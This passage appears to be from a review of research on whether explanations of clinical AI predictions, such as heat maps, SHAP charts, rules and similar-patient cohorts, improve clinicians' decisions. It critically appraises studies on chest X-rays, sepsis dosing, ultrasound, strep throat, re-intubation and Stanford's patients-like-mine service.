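With the biased model, heat maps recovered 2.3 points of the lost accuracy, but the interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2. The heat maps could therefore have slightly reduced accuracy or recovered more than half the loss. Halving the interval's width would take about four times as many clinicians, or many more cases from each.

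Clinicians could have noticed the bias from the heat maps. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* (2023) describes one model that researchers trained to predict age but presented as a predictor of pneumonia. It rated patients aged 80 or over as likely to have pneumonia, and its heat map highlighted bones outside the lungs, whose density is a clue to age. Some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who did not have it.

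The map faithfully showed what the model was using, but clinicians still had to notice that the highlighted area was irrelevant, work out why a model might use it, and discount the prediction. A written rule such as "age 80 or over: pneumonia likely" would make the flaw much more obvious, but Jabbour and colleagues did not test one.

The experiment also shows that a minority of biased predictions can cancel the benefit of good ones. Based on the point estimates, predictions without heat maps lower clinicians' average accuracy once more than about a fifth of them come from the biased model. With heat maps, the threshold is about a third. Both thresholds are rough, and a hospital would rarely know what share of its own predictions were biased.

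### Sepsis doses and ratings of usefulness

Jabbour and colleagues could score each diagnosis as right or wrong. Many treatment decisions have no agreed answer, so an experiment can measure how much explanations influence those decisions but not whether they make them more accurate.

Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, studied one such decision. They asked 86 intensive-care doctors to choose doses of intravenous fluid and of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, for patients with sepsis. Each doctor treated 16 simulated cases. The first four were practice, and the other 12 covered four conditions:

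- The patient's data alone.
- The data and a chart of the doses that other doctors had given to similar patients.
- The data and the doses recommended by AI Clinician, a program trained on 17,083 patients with sepsis from MIMIC-III.
- The data, the recommended doses and an explanation.

Different doctors saw the same patient under different conditions, so the researchers could compare their doses. Compared with the doses of doctors who saw only the data, the program's recommendation shifted fluid doses by an average of 90 ml an hour and vasopressor doses by 0.05 micrograms per kilogram per minute. Adding an explanation had no detectable further effect, as the shift was 85 ml an hour for fluids and unchanged for the vasopressor.

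A change in either direction counts as a positive shift, so ordinary variation between doctors inflates these shifts. The 90 ml figure is therefore an unreliable measure of how strongly the program influenced doctors, but this variation matters less when comparing recommendations with and without explanations.

After the experiment, doctors rated the explanations' usefulness on a scale from 1 to 5, with an average of 2.22 among doctors in training and 1.97 among senior doctors. Doctors who gave higher ratings did not follow the explained recommendations more closely, and doctors' attitudes to AI before the experiment did not predict how closely they followed its advice. A hospital that chose an explanation by surveying doctors could therefore easily choose one that had no effect on prescribing.

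The explanation was weak. AI Clinician uses K-means to sort patients into 750 states and recommends doses for each state. The explanation listed the five measurements on which the patient was closest to the state's average. This helped show why the patient belonged to that state, but not why patients in it should get a particular dose. Some doctors commented that the listed measurements did not seem physiologically plausible.

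The chart of other doctors' doses is more like a pattern cohort, since it showed how earlier patients in the same state had been treated. However, it did not show their outcomes, and no readable rule defined the state. The chart changed fluid doses by 70 ml an hour, which was not statistically significant. This result does not show that the chart influenced doctors less than the program did, because that would require a direct comparison of the two conditions, and the recommended doses also differed.

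### Whether the content of an explanation matters

An explanation may influence clinicians simply by being there. Nagendran and colleagues cite an earlier experiment outside medicine in which explanations made people more likely to follow advice, but good explanations had no more effect than poor ones. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), participants welcomed explanations and looked at them, but did not accept significantly more recommendations or feel more confident. That study was also not about treating patients, but about scheduling staff, which is a different task.

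One way to test whether explanations improve clinicians' decisions is to show clinicians false ones. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (2026) did this for ten cases by shuffling the measurements and their stated contributions to the recommended insulin dose. Experts checked that none of the shuffled explanations described a rare but plausible situation. The doctors did not know that the explanations were faulty. If doctors respond to a shuffled explanation as they do to a genuine one, they are probably not using its content.

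*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) measured attention directly, using glasses with cameras that recorded where doctors looked. In a simulation suite with a mannequin, 19 intensive-care doctors chose doses, saw a recommendation with four kinds of explanation, and then revised their doses if they wished. They made an average of 962 fixations (moments when the gaze rests on something) on the screen when the advice was unsafe and 704 when it was safe. For each explanation, the averages were 94 when the advice was unsafe and 75 when it was safe, a difference too small for a study of this size to confirm.

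Doctors mostly resisted unsafe vasopressor advice. Their final doses differed from it by an average of 0.30 micrograms per kilogram per minute, compared with 0.04 for safe advice. But the explanations could not have helped them tell safe advice from unsafe, because each patient's explanations were identical in both versions. The researchers suggest a better design with six conditions, combining safe or unsafe advice with a good explanation, a poor one or none.

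### Ten clinicians estimating gestational age

In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) compared all three conditions on a task with known answers. Nine sonographers and an obstetric registrar estimated gestational age from 65 ultrasound images of the fetal head. They worked first unaided, then at least a day later with a model's prediction, and at least a day after that with both the prediction and an explanation.

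The explanation matched parts of the image with parts of earlier images, as in "this looks like a 30-week fetus". This makes it closer to a display of similar patients than a SHAP chart is.

| | Unaided | Prediction | Prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error, days | 23.5 | 15.7 | 14.3 |
| Estimates within the model's predicted range | 35% | 70% | 73% |
| Weight of advice | – | 0.65 | 0.71 |
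| Appropriate reliance | – | 65.8% | 69.2% |
| Confidence, from 1 to 5 | 3.18 | 3.33 | 3.39 |

The prediction made a large difference, but the further fall of 1.4 days with explanations was not significant. Confidence was the only measure in the table that rose significantly when explanations were added. Agreement with "I trust the algorithm" fell slightly, from 3.30 to 3.00 out of 5, which could easily be chance.

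The effect of explanations varied widely around this average. Six of the ten participants became more accurate with explanations, and two of them reduced their errors by 7.1 days each. The other four became less accurate, including two whose errors grew by more than four days. One of those two reported losing interest in what the algorithm "thought", while the other had found the explanations interesting. The 95% interval for the average effect, calculated from the published changes for each participant, runs from 4.5 days better to 1.7 days worse.

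All participants saw the conditions in the same order, so practice may account for some of the 1.4 days. The task was also unfamiliar, because sonographers normally measure the head and compare the result with a growth chart rather than judge by eye. The model's average error was 9.4 days, so participants would have done better on average by copying its estimates.

#### Measuring appropriate reliance on a number

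Because the task has no simple right or wrong answer, Nicolson and colleagues measured appropriate reliance by comparing errors. They counted any move towards the model's estimate as reliance, and judged the model better if its estimate was closer to the truth than the participant's unaided one.

The definition doesn't require a cutoff for how many days off an estimate must be to count as wrong. But it gives the same credit for moving one day towards a better estimate as for moving 20. Someone who always copied the model would also score well if the model was usually better. Hospitals using this measure should report it alongside the average error, and separately for cases where the model was worse.

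Participants who rated the explanations as helpful tended to improve more (a correlation of 0.74). This does not necessarily contradict the sepsis study, because Nagendran and colleagues compared ratings with how close decisions were to the advice, while Nicolson and colleagues compared them with the change in error. The correlation comes from only ten people, who gave their ratings afterwards. No characteristic recorded beforehand, such as age or experience, predicted who would benefit, so a hospital could not have used these results to decide which staff should see explanations.

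### SHAP with a clinical explanation

*Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations reveals effects on clinical decision* (2025) reported more favourable results. The participants were 63 surgeons and physicians who had prescribed blood products before surgery. They made decisions before and after seeing a tool's advice, with six cases for each of three formats: the result alone, the result with a SHAP chart, and the result with both a SHAP chart and an explanation in clinical terms. The researchers varied the order of the formats to balance out practice effects.

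Doctors accepted the advice most readily when it came with both SHAP and a clinical explanation. Average weight of advice rose from about 0.5 with the result alone to 0.6 with SHAP and 0.7 with both. Scores on a standard usability questionnaire, which runs from 0 to 100, were 60.3, 68.5 and 72.7 in the same order. Trust and satisfaction also rose.

The study separates explanations from predictions and has more participants than many studies of this kind. It is good evidence that clinical wording makes a SHAP chart more acceptable. But the clinical explanation always came with a chart, so the study can't show whether the wording would have worked as well alone.

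It also doesn't show that doctors made better decisions. The main outcomes were acceptance, trust, satisfaction and usability, and the abstract mentions neither accuracy nor deliberately wrong advice. Greater acceptance was an improvement if all the advice was correct, but if some was wrong, the same persuasive explanation might have led doctors to give unnecessary transfusions or withhold necessary ones.

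The increase varied among groups of doctors. Senior doctors' weight of advice more than doubled, from 0.34 to 0.73. Among doctors in surgical departments, it rose only from 0.48 to 0.58, a change that was not significant. An average across departments could therefore be a poor guide to how a particular surgical team would respond.

Explanations do not always make advice more persuasive. In *The influence of explainable vs non-explainable clinical decision support systems on rapid triage decisions* (2023), 32 physicians each estimated the chance of survival for 59 patients before and after seeing a tool's estimate. About half of the tool's estimates came with an explanation. The median weight of advice was 0.35 without an explanation and 0.31 with one.

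#### Two cases with wrong advice

Wysocki, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, included wrong advice alongside SHAP charts. They studied CORONET, a tool that advises whether to admit people with cancer and COVID-19 to hospital. Twenty-three health professionals judged five invented cases with its score and recommendation, then five more with an explanation that combined a SHAP chart with a plot of earlier patients' scores and outcomes.

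Each set included one patient whom the tool wrongly recommended sending home. Of the 23 participants, 15 followed this advice without an explanation and 11 followed it with one. The explanation may not have caused the difference, because the two patients were different and everyone saw the cases in the same order. One patient had kidney trouble and complications from the breakdown of a tumour after chemotherapy, and the other had recently had chemotherapy. The second patient's need for admission may have been easier to recognise.

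Both errors arose because CORONET covers only COVID-19 severity, not cancer emergencies. A SHAP chart can't show a doctor a danger that the model leaves out. A list of earlier patients has the same weakness if its patterns omit the relevant condition.

Another possible risk is that explanations reassure people who already agree with the tool, as Wysocki and colleagues suggest. When participants agreed with the tool, they took a median of 38 seconds with an explanation and 48 without. When they disagreed, they took 84 seconds with an explanation and 61 without, though this second difference was not significant. Practice could also explain the faster decisions, because the cases with explanations always came second.

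### The re-intubation experiment

*Resolving the bias-precision paradox with stochastic causal representation learning for personalized medicine* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger improvement. The researchers used a model called GITO to predict whether intensive-care patients would need a breathing tube again within six hours of its removal. Nine clinicians (three senior doctors, three residents and three medical students) judged the same 205 cases with and without the model's help. Their accuracy rose from 59.5% without it to 73.2% with it.

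When clinicians had help, they always received both a prediction and an explanation listing the measurements that contributed most to it. There was no prediction-only condition, so nobody can tell how much of the 13.7-point gain came from the explanation. GITO alone was right in 75.6% of cases, so clinicians would have done slightly better overall if they had ignored the explanation and copied every prediction.

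Overall accuracy treats both kinds of error alike. The published percentages imply roughly these numbers:

| | Missed re-intubations | False alarms | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians alone | 16 | 67 | 59.5% |
| Clinicians with GITO | 9 | 46 | 73.2% |
| GITO alone | 25 | 25 | 75.6% |

These numbers are based on 89 of the 205 patients needing the tube again. The paper gives this group as both 43% of patients and 67 patients, which would be only 33%, but 89 matches GITO's published accuracy and recall. Clinicians using GITO missed far fewer of these patients than GITO did alone, but raised more false alarms. That may be a good tradeoff, because a missed case can lead to respiratory failure, while a false alarm usually means keeping the tube in longer. The difference also shows that the clinicians did not simply copy GITO. But they were already more cautious than GITO when working alone,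 so it is not evidence that the explanation improved their judgement.

The time clinicians spent also suggests this. They took 205.6 minutes for all the cases without help and 52.6 minutes with it, or about 60 and 15 seconds a case. Fifteen seconds leaves little time to examine a patient's data, a prediction and an explanation. Six of the nine had already judged the cases unaided, so familiarity may explain some of the difference.

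Zhang and colleagues argue that clinicians used the explanations to correct their mistakes, because many revised wrong answers after seeing the explanations. But clinicians who accepted the prediction without reading the explanation would have revised the same answers. The paper elsewhere describes the experiment as involving three clinicians, so the sample needs clarifying.

GITO was wrong in about 50 cases. The researchers could use their existing data to report how often clinicians who had been right about those patients changed their minds. A comparison with clinicians given only the predictions would then show whether explanations made such mistakes more or less common.

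#### Small gains without better discrimination

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) measured the effect of explanations separately from that of advice. Adding written explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points when participants received a single combined recommendation, and by 3.8 points when the advice was broken down by type of data. But the effect of explanations on how often participants followed the advice did not differ measurably between correct and incorrect advice, so the paper warns against treating the gain as evidence that participants had become better at telling correct advice from incorrect advice.

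The effect of explanations may depend on the user's expertise. Lack and colleagues describe experiments by Xu and colleagues in which participants diagnosed skin conditions with help from an AI and several kinds of explanation, including some written by a language model. Explanations made lay participants more likely to defer to the AI, while experienced primary care physicians were better at resisting wrong advice. Hospitals should be cautious about applying results from the general public to their doctors, or from senior doctors to students.

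### What the systematic reviews count

Reviews of this research find many positive results but often combine different outcomes. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* covers 34 studies that measured clinical decisions, of which 23 reported better diagnostic performance and four found no significant change. One of the positive studies reports a rise from 78.8% to 80.9% with example-based explanations. Another reports a rise from 82.5% to 88.5% in neurosurgical diagnosis, but its AI assistance included the explanation, as in the re-intubation experiment. Not all 23 positive studies therefore show that the explanations themselves helped.

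Trust is easier to measure than whether decisions improve. Of the 140 studies in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, 57 measured trust explicitly, and 41 of those relied on clinicians' own reports. Fifty-three studies examined explanations or displays of uncertainty. Of these, 38 reported benefits such as clearer output or more accurate diagnosis, and 22 found that some formats increased mental effort or over-reliance. Some studies found both.

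Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues (2024), in *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI*, looked for experiments and surveys on explanations and trust, and ten of the 778 articles they screened met their criteria. In five studies, explanations increased trust. In three they had no significant effect, and in two they could increase or decrease it. All ten studies had at least a moderate risk of bias. One involved only two physicians, and another did not clearly report how many clinicians took part.

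The same review includes studies in which explanations affected trust and accuracy differently. In a study of 223 physicians reading chest X-rays, explanations improved the accuracy of emergency and internal medicine doctors but not of radiologists, and had no meaningful effect on either group's confidence. In another, 41 practitioners making chemotherapy decisions were more inclined to accept explained recommendations, but the explanations did not help them spot wrong ones. Measuring only confidence or acceptance would have missed both the improved accuracy in the first study and the failure to catch errors in the second.

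Few studies measure enough to detect such differences. *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine* (2025), a scoping review, found only five studies that recorded clinicians' performance, their decisions to accept or reject advice, and their attitudes. Performance was the most common measure, but better performance alone doesn't show that clinicians relied on the advice appropriately.

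The published version of the review (2026) reports that explanations often increased trust in accurate systems and reduced it in error-prone ones, as a hospital would want, but sometimes made clinicians more likely to accept wrong advice. More experienced clinicians generally trusted AI less, which is reasonable if they have less to gain from it. However, individual clinicians often could not tell which recommendations to reject.

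## Whether clinicians prefer rules and similar patients to other explanations

Cai and colleagues did not test their pattern cohorts with clinicians. The closest evidence comes from a Stanford service that searched past records on request and from other tools, most of which offered only a rule or only similar patients.

### A familiar rule and an AI with examples

In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, Gomez, Smith and colleagues (2024) studied 121 American clinicians who treat patients remotely: 60 physician assistants, 48 physicians and 13 nurse practitioners. Each judged eight patients with sore throats from a short description and a smartphone photo of the throat. For each patient, they decided whether the cause was strep throat, a bacterial infection, and chose supportive care, antibiotics or a referral for a test.

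For the first four patients, participants saw the Modified Centor Score, a readable point score based on age, fever, cough, swollen neck glands and discharge on the tonsils. For the other four, they saw an AI's diagnosis with one of three kinds of support, assigned at random. One group saw the AI's accuracy figures, and another saw a bar chart of how much four visible signs, such as redness and pus, had contributed to the diagnosis. The third saw four earlier patients. Two looked similar to the current patient and had the diagnosis the AI predicted, and two had the opposite diagnosis.

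| | Centor score | AI and accuracy figures | AI and feature contributions | AI and similar examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strep cases identified | 10% | 62% | 60% | 62% |
| Strep-free cases identified | 75% | 77% | 65% | 90% |
| Agreement with the tool | 42% | 69% | 63% | 76% |
| Strep-free patients referred for a test | 30% | 45% | 51% | 40% |
| Trust, from 1 to 7 | 4.95 | 4.65 | 4.62 | 4.82 |
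| Self-rated understanding, from 1 to 7 | 5.20 | 4.68 | 4.97 | 4.82 |

Participants agreed with the AI significantly more often when they saw examples than when they saw feature contributions. Nearly all of the difference came from patients without strep.

The researchers wrote the mock-up AI's answers by hand, and every answer was correct. Agreeing with it therefore meant being right, and each agreement figure is the average of the two figures above it. The examples may have helped clinicians judge the photo, or only made the advice more persuasive. If the AI had been wrong, participants would have seen two similar-looking patients who seemed to confirm the mistake. A pattern cohort is less one-sided because its members usually have different outcomes. In Patient A's highest-risk group, for example, 46 patients died and 79 survived.

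The comparison with the Centor score is much weaker. The score gave a probability of strep of 11% to 17% for patients who had it and 5% to 10% for those who did not. For the first group, Gomez and colleagues counted only a diagnosis of strep as agreeing with the score. A clinician who sensibly read 17% as "probably not strep" and always answered "negative" would have agreed with the score in half the cases and missed every infection. All participants also used the score before the AI, and on different patients. The results therefore do not show that a readable rule leads to worse diagnoses than an AI with explanations. They also cannot show how much any explanation added, because no participant saw the AI's diagnosis without one.

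Participants nevertheless trusted the Centor score more than the AI when the AI showed accuracy figures or feature contributions, and they referred fewer strep-free patients for tests when using the Centor score. When the AI showed similar examples, neither trust nor these referrals differed significantly from those with the Centor score. But they did not differ significantly between the three AI displays either, so the study does not establish that clinicians trust examples more than bar charts.

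Gomez and colleagues attribute trust in the Centor score largely to familiarity, since clinicians know it well and bodies such as the American College of Physicians endorse it. A hospital introducing patterns from a new program could not expect the same trust just because the patterns are readable.

### Heart specialists and a two-condition rule

For *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026) interviewed 12 cardiologists, two heart failure nurses and an internist in Germany. All 15 saw the same patient, whom a random forest had rated as likely to deteriorate soon from heart failure, based on seven blood measurements. They compared three explanations of that prediction:

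- A SHAP bar chart.
- A table of counterfactuals, which are hypothetical versions of the patient with some values changed and a different predicted risk.
- A rule from a method called Anchors, which gives conditions that lead the model to a particular prediction. The rule had two conditions and placed the patient in a risk band of 67% to 100%.

Twelve participants ranked SHAP first, and ten ranked the rule last. They found the rule clear and quick to read, but ten considered it too simple to add much. "I already knew that," the internist said. Four objected that the risk band was too wide, and one said it would not help a doctor decide which patient to see first.

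The interviews suggest that the rule is more useful than its ranking implies. Two participants ranked it first, but eleven made positive comments about its usefulness and two made negative ones, compared with ten positive and four negative for SHAP. Some thought the rule would suit a discharge letter, a general practitioner or a doctor working outside their own specialty.

The rule also contained less information than the chart, so clinicians may have preferred SHAP partly because it showed more of the patient's measurements. A list of pattern cohorts would address some of the complaints by covering more measurements and giving a death rate and a number of patients instead of a wide band. But it could still repeat what specialists already know. Intensive-care doctors, for example, know that slow breathing with high carbon dioxide is dangerous.

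Participants did not always understand the explanations they liked. Seven were unsure at some point what the SHAP values meant, and six misread the counterfactuals as a series of measurements over time. One cardiologist warned that a counterfactual with higher haemoglobin could prompt an inappropriate transfusion. The interviews covered one case and did not test whether any explanation improved decisions.

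Haas, Högemann and Thomas describe two similar studies. In one, 10 clinicians preferred SHAP to two other kinds of explanation for predictions of COVID-19 hospitalisation. In the other, 11 clinicians liked SHAP because it was easy to interpret. They also thought weighted rules resembled clinical reasoning, but considered them less suitable for complex cases. The three studies had similar results, but together they involved only 36 people.

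Eight of the German participants wanted a combination of explanations. Haas, Högemann and Thomas therefore suggest showing SHAP by default, with counterfactuals and rules available on request. Like Rudin, they prefer models that are readable by design where feasible.

### What a popular hybrid contained

A survey in Bangladesh seems more favourable to rules. *Bridging the Trust Gap* (Yesmin, Shirmin and Bristy, 2026) describes a tool that estimates health risks in pregnancy. It uses 12 fuzzy rules based on obstetric guidelines. In fuzzy logic, a patient can partly meet a condition, so a woman of 22 might count as partly "young" and partly in the "optimal" age range. The rules produce a score from 0 to 100, which an XGBoost model uses alongside seven other inputs.

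Fourteen clinicians each chose between three displays for three patients:

| Display | Low-risk patient | Medium-risk patient | High-risk patient | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzy rules, SHAP and clinical measurements | 11 | 11 | 8 | 30 |
| SHAP alone | 1 | 3 | 6 | 10 |
| Risk score with minimal context | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Participants chose the hybrid in 30 of the 42 choices, but it added both rules and clinical measurements to SHAP. Nobody saw the rules without SHAP, or SHAP with the measurements but no rules. The measurements alone could therefore account for much of the hybrid's lead, especially since participants said they valued seeing them alongside the risk analysis. A fair test of the rules would compare two displays that differ only in whether they include the rules.

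The hybrid's lead was smallest for the high-risk patient, for whom six of the 14 chose SHAP alone. With so few people, this could be due to chance. All 14 had less than five years' experience, so the results may not apply to senior staff. The explanations also did not seem especially clear, with average ratings of about 3 out of 5.

Clinicians' preferences are also weak evidence of whether a model should be used. According to SHAP, the most important input to Yesmin and colleagues' model was a score for regional access to healthcare. Yesmin and colleagues generated this score from public regional data and added it to the original records. A clinician could like the layout of the explanation without being able to tell whether that input should influence a patient's estimated risk.

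### Text, charts and understanding

The cardiologists compared a chart, a table and a sentence, each with different content, so their preferences may reflect the format as well as the kind of explanation. Rago, Palfi and colleagues (2024) tried to separate these effects in *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension*. They used QCancer, a regression model that estimates cancer risk, and recruited 94 members of the public and 69 medical students, but no group of practising clinicians.

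Participants saw SHAP charts and a simpler explanation, Occlusion-1, which was shown as either a chart or text. Occlusion-1 replaces one of the patient's values with that of a healthy reference patient and records how much the prediction changes. In one example, the model gives a 65-year-old woman a 31.9% risk of cancer of the stomach or oesophagus. Without her difficulty swallowing, it would give her 1.1%, so the text attributes an increase of 30.8 percentage points to that symptom.

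Even this simple explanation is easy to misread. The text also attributes 28.7 points to the woman's age, 22.1 to indigestion, 17.7 to smoking and 11.3 to loss of appetite, and subtracts 2.2 for her weight. The total is 108 points, more than three times her actual risk. Each figure is correct on its own, but they overlap because the model gives a high risk only when several of these features occur together. SHAP values do not overlap this way, but their definition is more complicated.

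On a scale from 0 to 10, participants rated their own understanding as follows:

| | SHAP chart | Occlusion-1 chart | Occlusion-1 text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 5.62 | 5.49 | 6.55 |
| Medical students | 6.18 | 6.81 | 6.73 |

Rago and colleagues conclude that format often matters more than content. The public's ratings support this, because the same Occlusion-1 explanation scored about a point higher as text than as a chart, while the two charts scored almost the same. But the students rated the Occlusion-1 text and chart about equally, and neither group trusted one format significantly more than the other. The study also didn't test SHAP as text. It is therefore weak evidence that text is better for doctors, and most of the German cardiologists preferred a chart.

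Actual understanding was poor in both groups. A typical participant had a 24% to 39% chance of choosing the correct description of an explanation from four options, depending on the group and the explanation. Guessing would give 25%. The students did somewhat better than chance on Occlusion-1, but neither group recognised one explanation significantly better than the other.

Rago and colleagues also describe earlier work with general practitioners in Britain. In 26% of cases, the doctors changed how inclined they were to refer a patient after seeing QCancer's estimate, but they reversed their decision in only 3%. In a follow-up study, adding a chart of the features' weights did not increase trust in the algorithm or use of its advice. The researchers suspected that doctors found the chart hard to understand. A hospital displaying pattern cohorts could easily test whether format affects understanding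 by showing the same groups as sentences to some doctors and as a chart to others, then asking both what the death rates mean.

### Searching past records for similar patients

The idea of looking up similar patients by computer dates to at least 1972. *Bringing cohort studies to the bedside* describes a system from that year at Veterans Administration hospitals, which used the records of 678 people with lung cancer to estimate a new patient's prognosis. In 2011, doctors at Stanford searched past records for patients like a 13-year-old girl with kidney inflammation caused by lupus, to decide whether to give her drugs to prevent blood clots. Longhurst and colleagues proposed in 2014 that health record systems should offer such searches at the bedside, through what they called a "green button".

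*Bringing cohort studies to the bedside* describes how a search could start with earlier patients who match the current one on every chosen attribute, then relax one attribute at a time to find more. For a man with moderately high blood pressure, the search could include women, or people with any degree of high blood pressure, and eventually people with normal blood pressure. Each group has explicit conditions, so a doctor can immediately see who belongs to it. These groups are pattern cohorts, but the search starts from one patient instead of looking for patterns across the whole database.

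Between 2017 and 2019, Stanford tested a service in which doctors emailed a request and waited for a report on similar patients. Gombar, Callahan and colleagues (2019) explain in *It is time to learn from patients like mine* that they chose a service staffed by experts over an automatic button because health records are incomplete and biased. A clinician trained in informatics turned each question into a precise definition, a data specialist found the matching patients, and a data scientist analysed their outcomes.

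One doctor asked whether patients with a first, mildly raised result on a blood test for free light chains (fragments of antibodies) later develop cancer. The team defined "mildly raised" with exact limits, such as a kappa result between 2.1 and 5.0, and required other related results to be normal. The team compared 760 such patients with 1,012 whose first results were normal. The raised group developed blood cancers significantly sooner, even after matching on age, sex, earlier diagnoses and other characteristics. The published summary doesn't include either group's cancer rate, which a doctor would need to tell a patient how worried to be.

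#### What came of the first 100 requests

Callahan, Gombar and colleagues (2021) report in *Using aggregate patient data at the bedside via an on-demand consultation service* that 53 clinicians made the first 100 requests to the service, and 24 of them made more than one. The team completed 83 of the requests. Some of the others failed because too few patients matched or the data were missing.

The requesting clinicians reported that ten of the completed consultations changed patient care. Another 52 guided further research, and 27 led to no clear action. None of the 29 requests about the outcomes of approved drugs changed care. The 15 requests about prognosis or about links between laboratory results and outcomes were the closest to pattern cohorts, and four of them changed care.

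In one case, doctors asked about a child with mononeuritis multiplex, which damages several separate nerves. The team wrote a report summarising the diagnoses and treatments of 118 patients of similar age. The report and further tests suggested that the child's symptoms had followed a viral infection. The child improved after a trial of steroids and went home. The patient group plausibly helped with this rare condition, but the child might also have recovered without the report.

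The study did not measure whether patients did better overall. A consultation counted as changing care if the clinician said they would use it to treat the current patient or a similar future one. The clinicians had also chosen to use the service, so they may have been more enthusiastic than their colleagues.

Callahan and colleagues checked the service's treatment comparisons by testing pairs of drugs and outcomes that reference lists classify as unrelated. They found a false association in 27 of 137 pairs (20%) from one list and 7 of 42 (17%) from another, three to four times the 5% that the significance threshold would allow if chance were the only source of error. When they repeated some comparisons in two insurance databases, 68% of the results agreed in one and 74% in the other. Treatment effects are harder to establish than death rates, but a doctor who sees, without any statistical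 adjustment, that similar patients did better on one drug could easily make the same kind of mistake.

The median consultation took five days and would cost about $550 in a permanent service. That may be reasonable for a rare disease, but it is too slow for Patient A, whose condition was changing by the hour. CohortNet avoids the delay by finding groups in advance, but nobody checks whether a group suits the doctor's question.

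The team later founded a company, Atropos Health, to offer the idea more widely. HIT Consultant (2025) describes a Stanford pilot that aims to deliver evidence before a doctor asks for it, and a generative AI tool that can produce a full observational study in minutes. This speed could make similar-patient evidence practical for many more decisions, but it leaves less time for the expert review that Gombar and colleagues considered necessary. The pilot will measure time savings and influence on treatment decisions, but a study of whether patients benefit would also have to follow their outcomes.

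### How accurate the model was on similar cases

Past cases can also help a doctor decide whether to believe an opaque score. A tool can show how often the model was right about similar patients, instead of how many of them died. *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 272 American adults recruited online, who were not clinicians. They guessed whether a person earned more than $80,000 a year.

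The researchers first trained a random forest to make the same guess, and it was right 80% of the time. They then trained a decision tree to predict where the forest would be wrong. Each branch of the tree ended in a group of people who met the same conditions, and the researchers calculated the forest's accuracy in each group. These groups resemble pattern cohorts, but participants saw only the forest's accuracy for similar individuals, such as 82.5%, not the conditions that defined the group.

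Everyone made 40 paid guesses after ten for practice, and learned after each one whether it was right:

| Information shown | Correct guesses |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| AI prediction | 79.0% |
| Prediction and overall accuracy of 80% | 79.6% |
| Prediction and accuracy on similar people | 81.5% |
| Prediction and the model's confidence | 82.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than people without the AI. Showing accuracy on similar people raised the score by 2.5 percentage points compared with showing the prediction alone, but the standard error of that difference is about 1.7 points, so the increase could be due to chance. Showing the model's confidence, which most software can report without searching for similar cases, did at least as well.

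Seeing either the AI's accuracy on similar people or its confidence made people less likely to follow a wrong prediction when the figure was low, but more likely to follow one when the figure was high. The researchers had selected the cases so that the AI made eight errors, four with a low figure and four with a misleadingly high one. Compared with people who saw only the prediction, those who saw accuracy on similar people had 45% lower odds of following the AI's errors when the figure was low and 88% higher odds when it was high. For those who saw the AI's confidence, the odds were 39% lower and 179% higher.

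*Beyond Confidence Scores* (2026), by several of the same researchers, applies these results to doctors. It describes accuracy on similar cases as especially valuable when the AI is confident but wrong. The original data show at most that, in such cases, this figure misled participants somewhat less than the model's confidence did, and the difference was not significant. Participants would have done better seeing the prediction alone.

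Doctors might also respond differently from these participants because they know far more about their patients than an online volunteer knows about a stranger's income, and they rarely learn within seconds whether a decision was right. A trial with doctors could report the figure for a pattern cohort, for example by showing that an opaque score had flagged 30 of the 46 patients who died in Patient A's highest-risk group. Unlike the volunteers, the doctors could then see which patients the figure came from and ignore it if Patient A differed from those patients in an important way.

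## Putting a tool into routine care: use, workload and legal requirements

Clinicians can say they like a tool in an interview and still ignore it on a busy shift. They have to fit it in among their other work, so its effect on patients depends on how often they open it and what they do next.

### What staff ask for

In the survey *Artificial intelligence adoption in French cardiovascular care*, 23% of 756 professionals used AI every week and 37% did not use it at all. They most wanted training and tools that fit into their existing work. For 60%, adoption depended on endorsement in guidelines, and for 25%, it depended on colleagues' success with the tool. Only 7.8% had formal training. Their odds of regular use were about three times those of professionals without it, but people who already like AI may be more likely to seek training.

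Requests for explanations are harder to interpret. In *Towards HCXAI*, Cadena-Yanez, Bernardini and Gómez interviewed six health professionals and surveyed 41. Participants consistently asked for explanations, but clinical validation and algorithmic bias ranked above explainability as influences on trust. Mingels and Penders (2026) reanalysed interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The clinicians mainly wanted to know how to act on an output, while the experts focused on technical characteristics and performance figures.

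Wu, Vera and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, heard a similar request from 16 HIV-care staff in South Carolina. They showed each participant a mock-up with LIME explanations for three hypothetical patients at low, medium or high risk of treatment failing to control the virus. One participant could already judge the risk from a patient's viral load and wanted "something to intervene on" instead. A list of pattern cohorts would not satisfy that request either, because it shows what happened to earlier patients without recommending a next step.

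The researchers conclude that participants wanted more explanation when the tool's estimate differed from their own. The clearest evidence comes from one participant, who would open the explanation if the tool rated a patient as high risk and they had expected moderate or low risk, but probably not if the two agreed. Others wanted the reasons either way, so they could deal with the causes. One said that if half of a patient's risk came from a lack of transport, they would fix that first. That might well help, but a LIME weight is not evidence that it would.

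Clinicians save time if they look at the tool's reasons only after disagreeing with it, but then nobody checks those reasons when the clinician and the tool make the same mistake, perhaps because both relied on an old entry in the record. One participant saw "injection drug use 2022" on the screen and asked when staff had recorded it. A cohort display could show doctors the pattern and the date of each reading on the first screen, without another click.

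The amount of explanation could also vary with the decision. Six of the 14 intensive-care staff whom Rahman and colleagues interviewed said the need for explanation depends on how complex the case is. A nurse contrasted predicting when a bed will become free with diagnosing pneumonia when it could be another lung disease.

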